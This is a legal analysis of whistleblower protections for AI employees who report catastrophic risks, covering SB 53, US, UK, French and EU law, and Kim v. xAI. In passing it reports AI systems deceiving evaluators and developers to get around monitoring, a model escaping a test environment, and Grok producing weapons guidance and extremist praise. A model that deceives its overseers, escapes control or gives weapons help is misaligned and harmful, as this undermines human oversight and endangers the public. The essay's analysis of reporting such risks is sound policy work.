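In Case B she has to connect the test results with a legal rule. She might know that the company has told investors its models cannot help with biological weapons, or she might think the release would breach the company's duties under SB 53. But the section refers to information that discloses a violation, and a week before release the company can say that it has not broken any law yet. Devin Kim's complaint against xAI has to overcome a similar objection, since it relies partly on unlawful acts that the company's neglect of safety would supposedly lead to. The Federal Circuit, which has decided most of the important cases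 on federal whistleblowers, held in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008) that federal employees need only reasonably believe that a violation is imminent.

California has a broader rule for state employees. The Government Code protects a state employee who, in good faith and to get it fixed, reports a condition that may significantly threaten public health or safety. A scientist at a state agency could therefore report a lawful but dangerous AI project with more protection than an engineer at OpenAI would have under section 1102.5(b).

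### Laws that also cover danger

The federal Whistleblower Protection Act, the best-known American law on reporting danger, covers current and former executive branch employees and job applicants, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* explains. They may report what they reasonably believe to be lawbreaking, serious mismanagement or waste, misuse of official power, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

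The Act could protect a government scientist who tests AI models, but not an employee of an AI company. Rulings on the Act still matter to the company employee because legislators have used nearly the same wording in laws that do cover private companies, including SB 53.

New York is the clearest example. Section 740 of its Labor Law once protected private employees only if the employer had actually broken a law and the violation endangered the public. Since January 2022, it has also protected an employee who reasonably believes that the employer's conduct either breaks a law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. She may report to a supervisor or a public body, but she must normally make a good-faith effort to notify her employer before going to a public body. She can skip this step if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious or she reasonably believes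 that her supervisor already knows and will not act.

Employees of federal contractors, which include many AI companies, have similar protection under section 4712 of title 41 of the United States Code. The engineer in Case B could report a substantial and specific danger to a member of Congress, an inspector general, an official who oversees the contract or a manager responsible for investigating misconduct. The section expressly requires several other kinds of wrongdoing to relate to a federal contract or grant, but it has no such express requirement for danger. The engineer could therefore argue that it covers any dangerous model, even one that the company does not sell to the government. The company would reply that Congress was concerned with federal contracts, not with everything a contractor does. The Department of Energy's own rule for its contractors covers dangers "to employees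 or to public health or safety" (Department of Energy, 2025).

### Chambers and the three factors

Teresa Chambers was chief of the US Park Police, which patrols federal parks and parkways around Washington. In 2003 she told a *Washington Post* reporter that a shortage of officers was putting the public at risk. The Interior Department placed her on leave and dismissed her in July 2004. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' claims, thought she had merely disagreed with a policy about which reasonable people could differ.

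In 2008, the Federal Circuit ruled that the Board had used the wrong test when it asked whether reasonable people could defend the policy. That question matters if an employee alleges gross mismanagement, but a defensible policy can still create a danger. The ruling helps anyone who reports a risk from AI, because her employer could easily find distinguished scientists who think the risk is exaggerated. Their disagreement would not defeat her claim on its own, although it could affect whether her belief was reasonable.

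The court then named three factors that help to decide whether a danger is substantial and specific:

1. How likely is the harm? An employee should have no protection if it could happen only under "speculative or improbable conditions".
2. When might it happen? A harm in the near future counts for much more than one in the distant future.
3. How bad would it be?

Under *Chambers*, the likelihood and timing of a harm determine whether the danger is specific, and the nature of the harm determines whether the danger is substantial. An employee has to show both, so a terrible harm cannot make up for a low probability. American negligence law is more flexible. Under a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, a court compares the cost of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. A 2% chance of a million deaths would justify very expensive precautions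 under that formula, but under *Chambers* the number of deaths would show only that the danger is substantial.

When Chambers's case returned to the Federal Circuit, the court held in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010) that the law protected one of her statements to the newspaper. She had said that traffic accidents had increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, which now often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. This statement identified both a harm that had already occurred and its cause. The court didn't decide whether the law also protected her vaguer remark that there were no longer enough officers to protect the city's green spaces. It held that the law didn't protect her for revealing that she had asked for $8 million more, because the figure by itself described no danger. An engineer who writes to a regulator would be wise to include both the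 harm and its cause in the same message.

### Remote and ill-defined dangers

The Federal Circuit's *Herman v. Department of Justice* (1999) is the case usually cited against protecting speculative warnings. Richard Herman was the chief psychologist at a federal prison camp in Florida. The camp had no dedicated room for inmates at risk of suicide, but a nearby military hospital had informally agreed to let it use one there. Herman urged the associate warden to get a written agreement or consider creating a room at the camp. He later argued that an inmate could be in danger if somebody "dropped the ball".

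The court decided that this danger was neither substantial nor specific. The hospital room was available, and the camp had not put anyone on suicide watch for at least three years. Herman could not identify an inmate who needed the room or show a "specific and substantial likelihood" that one would need it.

In 2008, the Federal Circuit cited *Herman* for the proposition that the law does not protect the disclosure of a danger "only potentially arising in the future". Taken literally, this would exclude most warnings, but the court went on to say that the danger must be substantial and specific. A later panel understood the exclusion to apply only to future dangers that don't meet that standard. The engineer's warning can therefore be protected even if nobody has died yet.

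The Federal Circuit also quoted the Board's view that an employee has no protection for revealing a "negligible, remote, or ill-defined peril" that involves no particular person, place or thing. The phrase comes from a 1997 Board decision, not from *Herman*. It strongly favors the company in Case A, but the words "or thing" help the engineer in Case B, who can name a model even though she cannot name a victim or a place.

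### A named victim, a known mechanism or a stated consequence

"Specific" could mean that the employee must name a victim, that she must explain how the harm would happen, or that she must say what the harm would be. If she had to name a victim, the law would exclude diffuse risks.

The history of the federal law strongly suggests that an employee who reports a danger doesn't have to know who would be harmed or when, or believe that harm is more likely than not. When Congress wrote the original provisions in 1978, a Senate committee gave two examples, which the courts still quote. The law would not protect an employee of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) who complained that the agency was not doing enough to protect the environment, but it would protect a nuclear regulator's engineer who said that a reactor's cooling system was inadequate. The engineer can't know who would be downwind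 in an accident or when it would happen. She also doesn't have to think a meltdown is likely, since a reactor with a poor cooling system might run safely for decades.

A disclosure can also be too general even when it names the victims. In the Federal Circuit case *Etzel v. EPA* (2024), Ruth Etzel, a paediatrician who ran the EPA's office for children's health, had said on television that a national strategy on lead had stalled and that "our kids will continue to be poisoned". The court accepted that she had specified who was suffering harm and from what, and nobody disputed that lead poisoning is serious. But she had not identified a measure missing from the strategy or any other specific flaw in it. The court placed her statements between the Senate committee's two examples and found them unprotected. Etzel argued that the Board had ignored her expertise, but the judges replied that even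 if her expertise made her beliefs reasonable, her statements were still too general.

The Federal Circuit's *Standley v. MSPB* (2017) involved a risk closer in scale to the ones AI employees fear. Vaughn Standley, an engineer at the Department of Energy, objected when his supervisor considered ending funding for a satellite instrument that detects nuclear explosions in space, arguing that the government might lose its ability to detect them. The Board found that he had not alleged any quantifiable harm or likelihood of harm, and had shown only a possibility "at an undefined point in the future". The court saw no error in these findings, which Standley had not challenged on appeal. Neither his case nor Etzel's is binding precedent, but both show how judges apply the test.

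Employees have done better when they described a particular failure. A safety expert at the agency that moves America's nuclear weapons objected to a plan to hand responsibility for safety to people without the right training. An appeals court let her claim proceed, without deciding whether she would win, and remarked that few areas are "more fraught with potential peril to public safety", according to Courthouse News. In a 1992 case, a body armour designer warned that soldiers would face much more powerful mines than those he had been told to design for.

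| Case | Who was in danger? | What was the cause? | What was the harm? | Protected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chambers (2010) | Unnamed drivers | Two officers on patrol instead of four | More accidents | Yes |
| Nuclear transport (2008) | Unnamed people | Unqualified staff responsible for safety | Serious injury | Yes, as alleged |
| Body armour (1992) | Unnamed soldiers | Armour designed for weaker mines | Death or maiming | Yes |
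| Herman (1999) | Possible future inmates | An informal agreement that might fail | Suicide | No |
| Standley (2017) | The public | The possible loss of one instrument | Unquantified | No |
| Etzel (2024) | Children | No particular flaw identified | Lead poisoning | No |

Each successful employee stated a harm and connected it to somebody's specific act or failure to act, though none named a victim. Herman also made such a connection, but he lost because the harm was too unlikely.

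The engineer in Case A can say what the harm would be, and she gives a number, 2%, which Standley lacked. But she cannot say how the model would kill anyone. A court could not check her number without a mechanism, and it would probably treat her report as a general criticism of the company's priorities, like the complaint that the EPA does too little for the environment.

The engineer in Case B has a much better claim. She can identify the model, the dangerous ability, the tests that revealed it and the date when strangers will get access. The company's best argument is that nobody will be hurt unless a criminal builds and uses a weapon, which may never happen. The body armour case helps her, because the danger to the soldiers also came from other people's decision to lay mines. However, soldiers at war can expect mines, whereas biological attacks are rare. She would need some evidence that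 people have tried to make biological weapons and that expert help removes an important obstacle.

An employee with a general fear can sometimes report a narrower danger. Suppose a model has already escaped from a test environment, as an OpenAI model did in July 2026, and the company is about to train a stronger one with the same security. An engineer who reports this identifies a particular flaw and something that has already gone wrong because of it, as Chambers did with the accidents on the parkway. Even if she worries much more about extinction than about another break-in, that should not count against her, because the test concerns what she discloses and what she reasonably believes it shows.

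New York's courts do not have to follow the federal rulings when interpreting section 740. They have had only a few years to apply the new wording, and a judge could accept a less detailed warning. An engineer who meets the federal test would still be safer.

### "Likely to be endangered" in Britain

In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects a worker who discloses information if she reasonably believes that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show one of several listed problems. One is that somebody's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". The disclosure does not have to involve a breach of law or an identified victim, and the danger may be outside the United Kingdom.

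The leading case on the difficult word "likely" is *Kraus v Penna Plc and Another* (2003), in which a human resources consultant warned a client that its planned redundancies could breach employment law and soon lost the work. According to Edwards, in *Public interest disclosures*, the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that "likely" requires more than a possibility or risk of a breach, so the information must tend to show that a breach is more probable than not.

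Later decisions have weakened *Kraus* without clearly replacing this formula. The tribunal had also said that a worker cannot rely on a reasonable but mistaken belief that a legal obligation exists. The Court of Appeal rejected that part in *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007). Two years later the House of Lords held in a disability discrimination case that "likely" meant only that something "could well happen". A tribunal could adopt that meaning for whistleblowers too, but few people would say that an event with a 2% chance of occurring could well happen.

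If "likely" describes the deaths, the *Kraus* formula produces an absurd result. A 2% chance of a million deaths is far below the 50% threshold, despite the 20,000 expected deaths, so the engineer in Case A would lose. But a waiter who reported a 51% chance that one customer would get food poisoning would win, although the expected harm is about half of one illness.

But *Kraus* was about whether an employer was likely to break the law. For health and safety, "likely" describes whether somebody will be endangered, not whether they will be harmed, and people in danger usually escape harm. The Employment Appeal Tribunal's decision in *Norbrook Laboratories (GB) Ltd v Shaw* fits this reading. A manager at a pharmaceuticals company had warned in several emails that his sales team was driving in dangerous snow, and the tribunal let his whistleblowing claim go ahead without requiring him to show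 that any of them would probably crash. The tribunal was mainly deciding whether separate emails could together form a disclosure, so the case illustrates the point but does not settle it.

The distinction matters a lot in Case B. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the company releases the model on schedule and, if it does, a 1% chance that somebody uses it to carry out an attack. The chance of an attack is then 0.9%, but there is a 90% chance that the release will expose the public to a 1% risk of mass death. A tribunal could easily find that people exposed to that risk are "endangered", and the engineer would then pass even the strict version of the test.

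In Case A, the result depends on what the 2% means. A bus whose brakes fail on one journey in fifty endangers its passengers every time it leaves the depot. The engineer might believe that training the new model carries this kind of risk. More often, people who give such estimates mean that they don't know whether a model like this would be dangerous at all, and think there is a 2% chance that it would be catastrophic and otherwise expect it to be harmless. On a strict reading, she would then believe that the model probably will not endanger anyone. It would be odd if her protection depended on this distinction, since the expected number of deaths is the same and many employees could not say which they meant. A tribunal would probably look for an easier way to decide the case.

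An employee who reports a danger must disclose information, and a general assertion of risk may not be enough. In *Capeling v TFX Group Ltd* (2026), a case before the Employment Appeal Tribunal, the sales manager of a medical device company had told a superior that the company lacked written contracts with some of the firms that dispensed its products, and that this put patients at risk. The company dismissed her shortly before her probation ended. The tribunal held that her statement about the missing contracts was information, but that her statement about the risk to patients was only an "unexplained and unspecified general assertion". It also held that someone with her position and knowledge of the business could not reasonably have believed that the missing contracts put patients at risk, because the company's standard terms applied where there was no separate contract.

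An engineer who tells her manager only that the model has a 2% chance of killing everyone has much the same problem as Capeling, because the figure is her opinion and the manager has learned nothing about the model. She could improve her position by adding facts, such as tests in which an earlier version deceived its evaluators, and explaining why they make a catastrophe more likely. In Case B, the test results are plainly information. A worker's expertise could help or hurt her, because the Employment Appeal Tribunal assesses a belief in light of the worker's circumstances. A biologist could explain why the model's instructions would work, but a tribunal would also expect her to notice if they wouldn't.

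The scale of the harm matters more if she wants to go public. British law makes it easiest to report to the employer and sets stricter conditions for disclosures to outsiders such as journalists. It relaxes some of those conditions if the problem is exceptionally serious, as a threat of mass death surely is. She must still reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, not act for personal gain, and behave reasonably in the circumstances, including in her choice of recipient. However serious the problem is, she has no protection unless her report contains information tending to show a danger.

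### The French alert right

French law avoids the problem with "likely" because it refers directly to risk. Article L4133-1 of the labour code, which dates from 2013, requires workers to alert their employer to products or manufacturing processes that pose a serious risk, and it sets no minimum probability. A small chance of a million deaths is a serious risk in the ordinary sense of the words.

The employer must tell her what it intends to do about the alert. If it disputes the danger or does nothing for a month, she can take the matter to the prefect, the national government's local representative. In Case B, the company would release the model three weeks before the month ended, though she could go to the prefect sooner if the company openly disputed the danger.

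It is harder to say whether the article covers AI. Parliament passed it after scandals over asbestos and the diabetes drug Mediator, which are both physical products. A finished model that the company sells is arguably a product too. In Case A, however, the model does not exist yet, so she would have to argue that training is a "manufacturing process". Training is how a company makes a model, but a French judge could easily find the argument strained.

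She might do better under France's general whistleblower statute, known as Sapin II, which Parliament broadened in 2022. It protects people who, in good faith and without direct payment, report information about a crime or other breach of law, or about a threat or harm to the public interest. A threat does not have to involve a product or break any rule. The statute allows her to go straight to the public with something she learned at work if the public interest is in imminent or manifest danger, in particular where there is a risk of irreversible harm.

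Of the laws discussed here, this one probably gives the engineer her best chance in Case A. Extinction is irreversible, and the statute requires neither a known victim nor a probability above 50%. But she still has to report information about a threat, and a French court could decide, as the British tribunal did with Capeling, that she has offered only an opinion.

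## Whistleblower laws written for AI

Legislators have begun to write whistleblower laws for AI. These laws mostly address the gap in California's general statute, which does not protect a private employee who reports a danger that breaks no law. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, protects some employees who report a risk of catastrophe, and a bill in Congress would protect many more. Since August 2026, the European Union has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. These measures cover only reporting, so none of them lets an employee refuse work.

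### The companies and employees SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers". According to National Law Review, these are companies that have trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is a general-purpose model like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Some duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

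Companies rarely disclose how much computing power they use, so outsiders disagree about which of them the law covers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* found only two publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and counted only OpenAI as large. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. But it also says that no existing model reaches the computing threshold, which would mean the law covers no companies.

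LawAI's count is almost certainly too low by now. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, and SpaceX's revenue should make xAI a large developer. In December 2025, Anthropic published a framework for complying with the Act, which suggests that it expects to be covered. Google's latest models probably needed at least as much computing power as the ones that took OpenAI and xAI over the threshold. California does not seem to have published a list, so an engineer at a smaller lab may not know whether she is protected.

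Even at a covered company, only a "covered employee" may rely on SB 53's new protection. The California Labor Code's *Labor Code section 1107* defines her as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. There are four kinds of incident:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them without authorisation, and this causes injury, death or loss of property.
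2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this kills or injures someone.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Luskin (2025) objects in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that employees should not have to wait for such dramatic events before they can blow the whistle. But the list describes the employee's job, not what she has to report, so she may warn of a catastrophe before anything has gone wrong.

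It is much less clear which jobs qualify. LawAI points out that a broad reading could cover anyone working on information security, because stolen weights are on the list, while a narrow one could cover only part of the safety team. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to safety are probably covered. The engineer in Case A, whose job is to train models, probably isn't. In Case B, she would qualify if she ran the tests on biological weapons, but perhaps not if she prepared releases and happened to read the results. So two people could send the same warning about the same model, and only one would have the new protection.

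SB 53 still helps employees outside the safety team, because it makes some kinds of carelessness illegal, and any employee may report violations of law under section 1102.5. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about that risk. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. So if the company in Case B is about to release the model without safeguards that its framework promised for such models, the engineer can allege a violation of law whatever her job is. The engineer in Case A cannot do this if the company is following its framework and accepts more risk than she would.

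### Cases A and B under the definition of catastrophic risk

A covered employee can also report a danger that breaks no law, but only if the danger is "specific and substantial" (section 1107.1) and results from a "catastrophic risk" (defined in section 1107).

| Part of the test | Case A: a general fear about a stronger model | Case B: a model that helps with a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| The risk comes from developing, storing, using or deploying a foundation model | Yes, from developing it | Yes, from deploying it |
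| The risk is foreseeable and material | Arguable | Probably |
| The model would materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage | Yes, if her fear is right | Yes for an epidemic, no for a small attack |
| The harm would arise from a single incident | Unknown | Yes, if one attack is large enough |
| The model would act in one of three listed ways | Only if she names one | Yes |
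| No exclusion applies | Probably | The company would dispute this |
| The danger is specific and substantial | Probably not | Probably |

The three listed ways are less restrictive than they look. The first is giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack, or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The third is evading the control of the developer or user. Many people who fear extinction from AI fear this loss of control, and the definition does not require an explanation of how a model would kill anyone after it escaped.

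The engineer in Case A could therefore strengthen her position considerably by saying that she expects the model to escape human control. The company would struggle to argue that this is unforeseeable, since the legislature wrote it into the statute. The definition also sets no minimum probability. A 2% chance of mass death is material in any ordinary sense, although a court might ask what the estimate is based on.

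She would have more trouble meeting the single-incident requirement. Suppose she thinks that AI systems will gradually take over the economy and the government until, decades from now, people can no longer protect themselves. That could be as deadly as a war, but the deaths might not arise from any one incident. LawAI gives a more modest example, in which one model could cause hundreds of deaths through separate channels and at different times.

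Even if she gets past the definition, she will probably fail on the word "specific". A risk of more than 50 casualties is already substantial, so the legislature must have meant "specific" to exclude something. Federal courts have interpreted the same two words, in the opposite order, for decades, and a California judge would probably consult their decisions, which favour employees who can point to a particular flaw. Her best answer is that a danger is specific enough once it fits one of the three listed routes. That reading is possible, but it makes the word nearly redundant.

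In Case B, the engineer fits the weapons route exactly. The company's best defence is the exclusion for information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. It would argue that every step the model describes is in a textbook or a journal. She could answer that the model is more useful than a library because it can correct a user's mistakes and guide their next step, as an expert would. Her strongest evidence would be a trial in which people with the model did much better than people with only the internet.

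She should also explain why an attack could be large. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill, less than half the casualties the statute requires. A model that made such an attack easier would be very dangerous, but it would create a catastrophic risk under SB 53 only if the attack could cause more casualties or a billion dollars of damage.

### Reporting under SB 53

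Section 1107.1, which FindLaw reproduces, lets a covered employee report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. She needs only reasonable cause to believe her information shows the danger. She may also use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline.

Luskin complains that the statute doesn't specify whether it means California's Attorney General or the U.S. Attorney General. This shouldn't matter much, because the U.S. Attorney General is a federal authority anyway. It matters more that a member of Congress may not count as a federal authority, as both Luskin and LawAI warn. The list omits journalists. It also omits the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports, so an employee who wants to report a danger that breaks no law must avoid that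 office.

The bigger problem is that the people she is allowed to tell might be unable to do anything. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless somebody is breaking the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. If the release in Case B is lawful, the engineer would be well protected in reporting it a week beforehand, but perhaps only her own managers could stop it.

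Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously through an internal process. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except those the employee has accused of wrongdoing. This quarterly sharing could help an employee whose manager keeps her concerns from the board. But monthly updates are too slow for Case B, and LawAI expects companies will often be able to work out who wrote a report, especially if only a few people may use the channel.

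An employee may use this process if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. A safety researcher with the same fear as the engineer in Case A could therefore use the process properly and still have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company identified and fired her.

Nobody outside government knows how often employees have used the new law. California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the Attorney General to publish an annual report on covered employees' disclosures, with the first due on January 1, 2027.

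Section 1107.1 does not protect refusing to work. It forbids a developer to retaliate against an employee "for disclosing" information, and the rest of the section deals with notices, reporting channels and lawsuits. A covered employee who tells her manager why she will not prepare a release is probably making a protected disclosure. If the company then fires her, a court will have to decide whether it fired her for the explanation or for the refusal. But SB 53 gives her no right to keep refusing if the company listens, investigates and then orders her to do the work.

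SB 53 may indirectly protect employees who refuse work. A separate clause of Section 1102.5 covers employees who refuse to take part in breaking the law, and SB 53 places new legal requirements on AI companies.

### The argument over the threshold

Critics mostly attack the number 50. LawAI says that the wording seems to treat a risk of 49 deaths as too minor to report to the government, and that such a threshold has no precedent in whistleblower law. New York's general statute has no minimum number of victims. The criticism is fair, although injuries also count, so 49 deaths and two serious injuries would be enough. Gantt gives a more realistic example of what the law leaves out. An employee's early warning that some chatbots can make users emotionally attached and contribute to psychotic episodes would probably not have qualified. The number of victims might eventually be large, but they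 would have been harmed in separate conversations, and the model would not have acted in any of the three listed ways.

Other objections concern the people and activities that the law omits. Contractors often test models for dangerous abilities, but the law does not protect them. According to the California State Assembly's committee analysis, legislators removed contractors from the bill in late amendments that also narrowed some kinds of critical safety incident to cases of actual harm. Luskin also criticises the exclusion of lawful federal activity, and points out that the government's atomic tests in Nevada were lawful and still harmed people. This exclusion could cover an engineer's concerns about what the armed forces might do with a model.

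SB 53 protects people who report catastrophic risk or violations of the act. *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), by two whistleblower lawyers, wrongly says that the law protects only those who report catastrophic risk. But the article is right that the law will give little protection to most AI workers with something important to report, such as bias in hiring software.

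The case for a high threshold is reasonable. A report to the government may contain trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. Gantt, who wants broader protection, accepts that companies have a legitimate interest in keeping some information secret. Other laws already deal with ordinary product defects, but few deal with a model that escapes or helps start an epidemic. LawAI also sees an advantage in limiting the protection to safety staff, because they are best placed to judge these risks and their reports should be better informed.

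The law would be of little use to an employee, however, if she had to estimate casualties before deciding whether to report. LawAI worries that the uncertainty will discourage reporting, which seems likely, because an employee who overestimates the casualties may lose her job. The legislature could have kept the high threshold for companies' duties and set a lower one for employees' reports.

The threshold of 50 people matters much less to employees who fear a global catastrophe, since such a catastrophe would kill far more. Reducing it to one would not help the engineer in Case A. She would gain more if the legislature removed the word "specific", dropped the single-incident rule or extended the protection to employees outside the safety team.

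### Kim v. xAI

Devin Kim's lawyers recast his worries about safety as reports of illegality. Kim joined xAI in April 2024. In Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), filed on June 9 in Santa Clara County, he says he began pressing for more safety work in December 2024. He says he warned in January 2025 that Grok, the company's chatbot, could give people usable guidance on making bombs or biological weapons. That July, he proposed stronger tests for biological risks and training the model to refuse dangerous questions.

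Kim also studied whether Grok treated racial groups differently. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". Kim then moved to the safety team full time and sent the legal department a report on discrimination in the model. According to the complaint, his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, had called AI safety "useless" and thought AI would kill everyone anyway. Ba fired him on September 15, saying the safety project was "not working out". Kim had planned to present his findings to the company's leaders that week.

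The complaint connects these concerns with existing laws:

| What Kim was worried about | A law he says was at stake |
|---|---|
| Grok could help people make bombs or biological weapons | A federal crime of spreading information about weapons, 18 U.S.C. § 842(p)(2)(B) |
| Grok discriminated by race and lacked safeguards | California Government Code § 11549.63 |
| xAI gave customers the impression that Grok was safe, accurate and unbiased | California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act and Unfair Competition Law |

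The weapons law is a poor fit because it applies to someone who passes on the information knowing that the recipient intends to use it for a violent crime, and a company with millions of users will rarely know that about any of them. Kim needs only reasonable cause to believe the law was violated, but the complaint doesn't describe anyone who used Grok to build a weapon. His warnings about discrimination are better supported, because he had studied the model's behaviour and the public had seen some of it.

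The passage from the Government Code is more relevant to employees who fear a catastrophe. It says the speed of AI development requires "proactive guardrails" against risks including bioterrorism and cyberattacks. As quoted in the complaint, it does not require anything of private companies, so it may be hard to violate. Kim's lawyers also cite it to support a public-policy claim, where it might be more useful because it comes fairly close to stating a policy against catastrophe.

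The consumer-protection argument could be the easiest for other employees to copy. If a company tells its customers that a model is safe, an employee who finds a serious flaw can report a misleading statement as well as a danger. SB 53 strengthens this argument by banning large developers from misleading the public about catastrophic risk. But the argument works only against a company that hides the risk. If an employer openly admits that its work might kill everybody, its engineers would have no misleading statement to report.

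xAI fired Kim two weeks before the governor signed SB 53, and the complaint does not rely on that law. Had it been in force, Kim would probably have been a covered employee from July 2025, when he joined the safety team and helped collect data on catastrophic risks. It is less clear whether he would have been covered in January, when he led a team that built research tools. His warnings about biological weapons would fit the law's definition of catastrophic risk, but his findings on racial bias would not. The project that Ba said was not working out seems to have been mainly about bias, so even under SB 53, xAI could have argued that it dismissed him over something the law does not cover.

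The complaint refers once to Kim's "protected refusal to participate in violations", but it does not describe any task he refused. The rest concerns reports, proposals and complaints. A victory for Kim would therefore help employees who warn about AI much more than those who refuse to work on it.

These are one side's allegations, and no court appears to have ruled on the case yet. Claims Journal reports that Kim is seeking unspecified damages and is now president of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety.

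### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois also have laws on frontier AI, but employees there should look first to the states' general whistleblower statutes. New York's frontier law, the RAISE Act, regulates the companies and seems to leave the protection of employees to section 740 of the Labor Law, which already covers reports of a substantial and specific danger.

Since January 2025, an amendment to Illinois's general Whistleblower Act has protected an employee who reports an activity that she believes in good faith poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. Illinois is thus an exception to the pattern that state laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, though Sayidali and colleagues treat New York as the only one.

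Neither statute requires 50 casualties, a single incident or a job in safety. An engineer who works in New York or Chicago can therefore report a wider range of dangers from AI than a colleague at the company's headquarters in San Francisco. In Case A, however, she would face the same difficulty with the word "specific".

### The EU Directive and the AI Act

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Since August 2, 2026, it has covered breaches of the AI Act. The Directive protects contractors, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. Unlike SB 53, it also protects relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. LawAI thinks the lack of protection for relatives in SB 53 could deter many people around San Francisco from reporting, because both members of a couple there often work in AI.

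The Directive may help the engineer more than section 1102.5 does. Both require a breach, but the AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", including risks to public health and safety. The Act's preamble mentions weapons of mass destruction and models that humans cannot control. A company that ignores such a risk may therefore be breaking the law even if nobody can say who would be harmed or when.

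In Case B, releasing the model without adequate safeguards could well be a breach. The engineer would not have to wait for the release, because the Directive also covers reasonable suspicions about breaches that are "very likely to occur". Section 1102.5 has no such wording, which could matter to someone with a week to act.

Case A is harder. If the company has not seriously examined whether the new model could escape human control, an engineer can report that. But if it has assessed the risk, taken precautions and decided to go ahead, she is in effect arguing that the law should demand more. The company could also rely on the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, although the duty to mitigate systemic risks expressly includes risks from development. The courts have not yet decided how the two provisions fit together.

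The Directive is more generous than SB 53 about going public. An employee can normally go public only if she has reported to an authority and it has not acted by the deadline, usually three months. But she can go straight to the public if she has reasonable grounds to believe the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest". The Directive gives an emergency and a risk of irreversible damage as examples. Because "manifest" is an alternative to "imminent", an obvious danger could qualify even if the harm might be years away.

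A planned release of a model's weights is a strong example of irreversible damage. The engineer in Case A also fears something irreversible, but the Directive still requires a breach. France's Sapin II statute uses a similar test for public disclosure but does not require a breach, so it would protect her better than the Directive's minimum standard for member states.

The Directive works through member states' national laws. It can protect an engineer in Dublin or Paris, but it is unlikely to help one in California whose company sells its models in Europe, and it does not apply to Google DeepMind's staff in London. Like SB 53, it protects people who report or disclose, but does not excuse them from doing the work in the meantime.

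### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a broader proposal, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, in the US Senate in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would apply to almost every private employer and protect employees, former employees and independent contractors who report an "AI violation" to a regulator, the Attorney General, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress or someone at work who can deal with the problem.

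An AI violation can be a breach of federal law or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. Such a failure doesn't have to be illegal, and the definition doesn't set a minimum number of casualties, list the ways the harm must occur or require it to come from a single incident. The employee need only reasonably believe that what she reports is an AI violation.

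The wording could leave people who report early unprotected. Read literally, the violation is the failure to respond to the danger, not the danger itself. If the engineer in Case B finds alarming test results on Monday and calls a regulator that afternoon, the company can argue that it had not yet failed to respond. She would be safer if she told her manager first and waited for an answer, or if the company already knew about the results and had decided to release the model anyway. A court might well protect her regardless, because it would be absurd to penalize the fastest warnings, but the sponsors could avoid the problem by protecting reports of the danger itself.

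In Case A, the bill would still require a specific danger, so the engineer's claim would probably fail. However, another part of the bill sets a much lower standard. It protects reports of any security lapse that "could potentially allow" someone to acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. She would not have to show that a theft was likely or that it would hurt anyone. If she also noticed that the company stored its model weights carelessly, she could safely report that. It's a little odd that the bill would protect her more readily for reporting that a model might be stolen than that it might kill millions of people.

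The bill has no clause on refusing work. It protects "any lawful act" in providing information, or in starting, testifying in or assisting an investigation or legal proceeding. Declining an assignment is lawful, but it does not provide information.

Congress has not passed the bill. According to the US Senate's record, it went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, proposed an amendment that would add nearly the same protections to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues say that the amendment improves on the original bill by adding contractors, but the original bill already included them.

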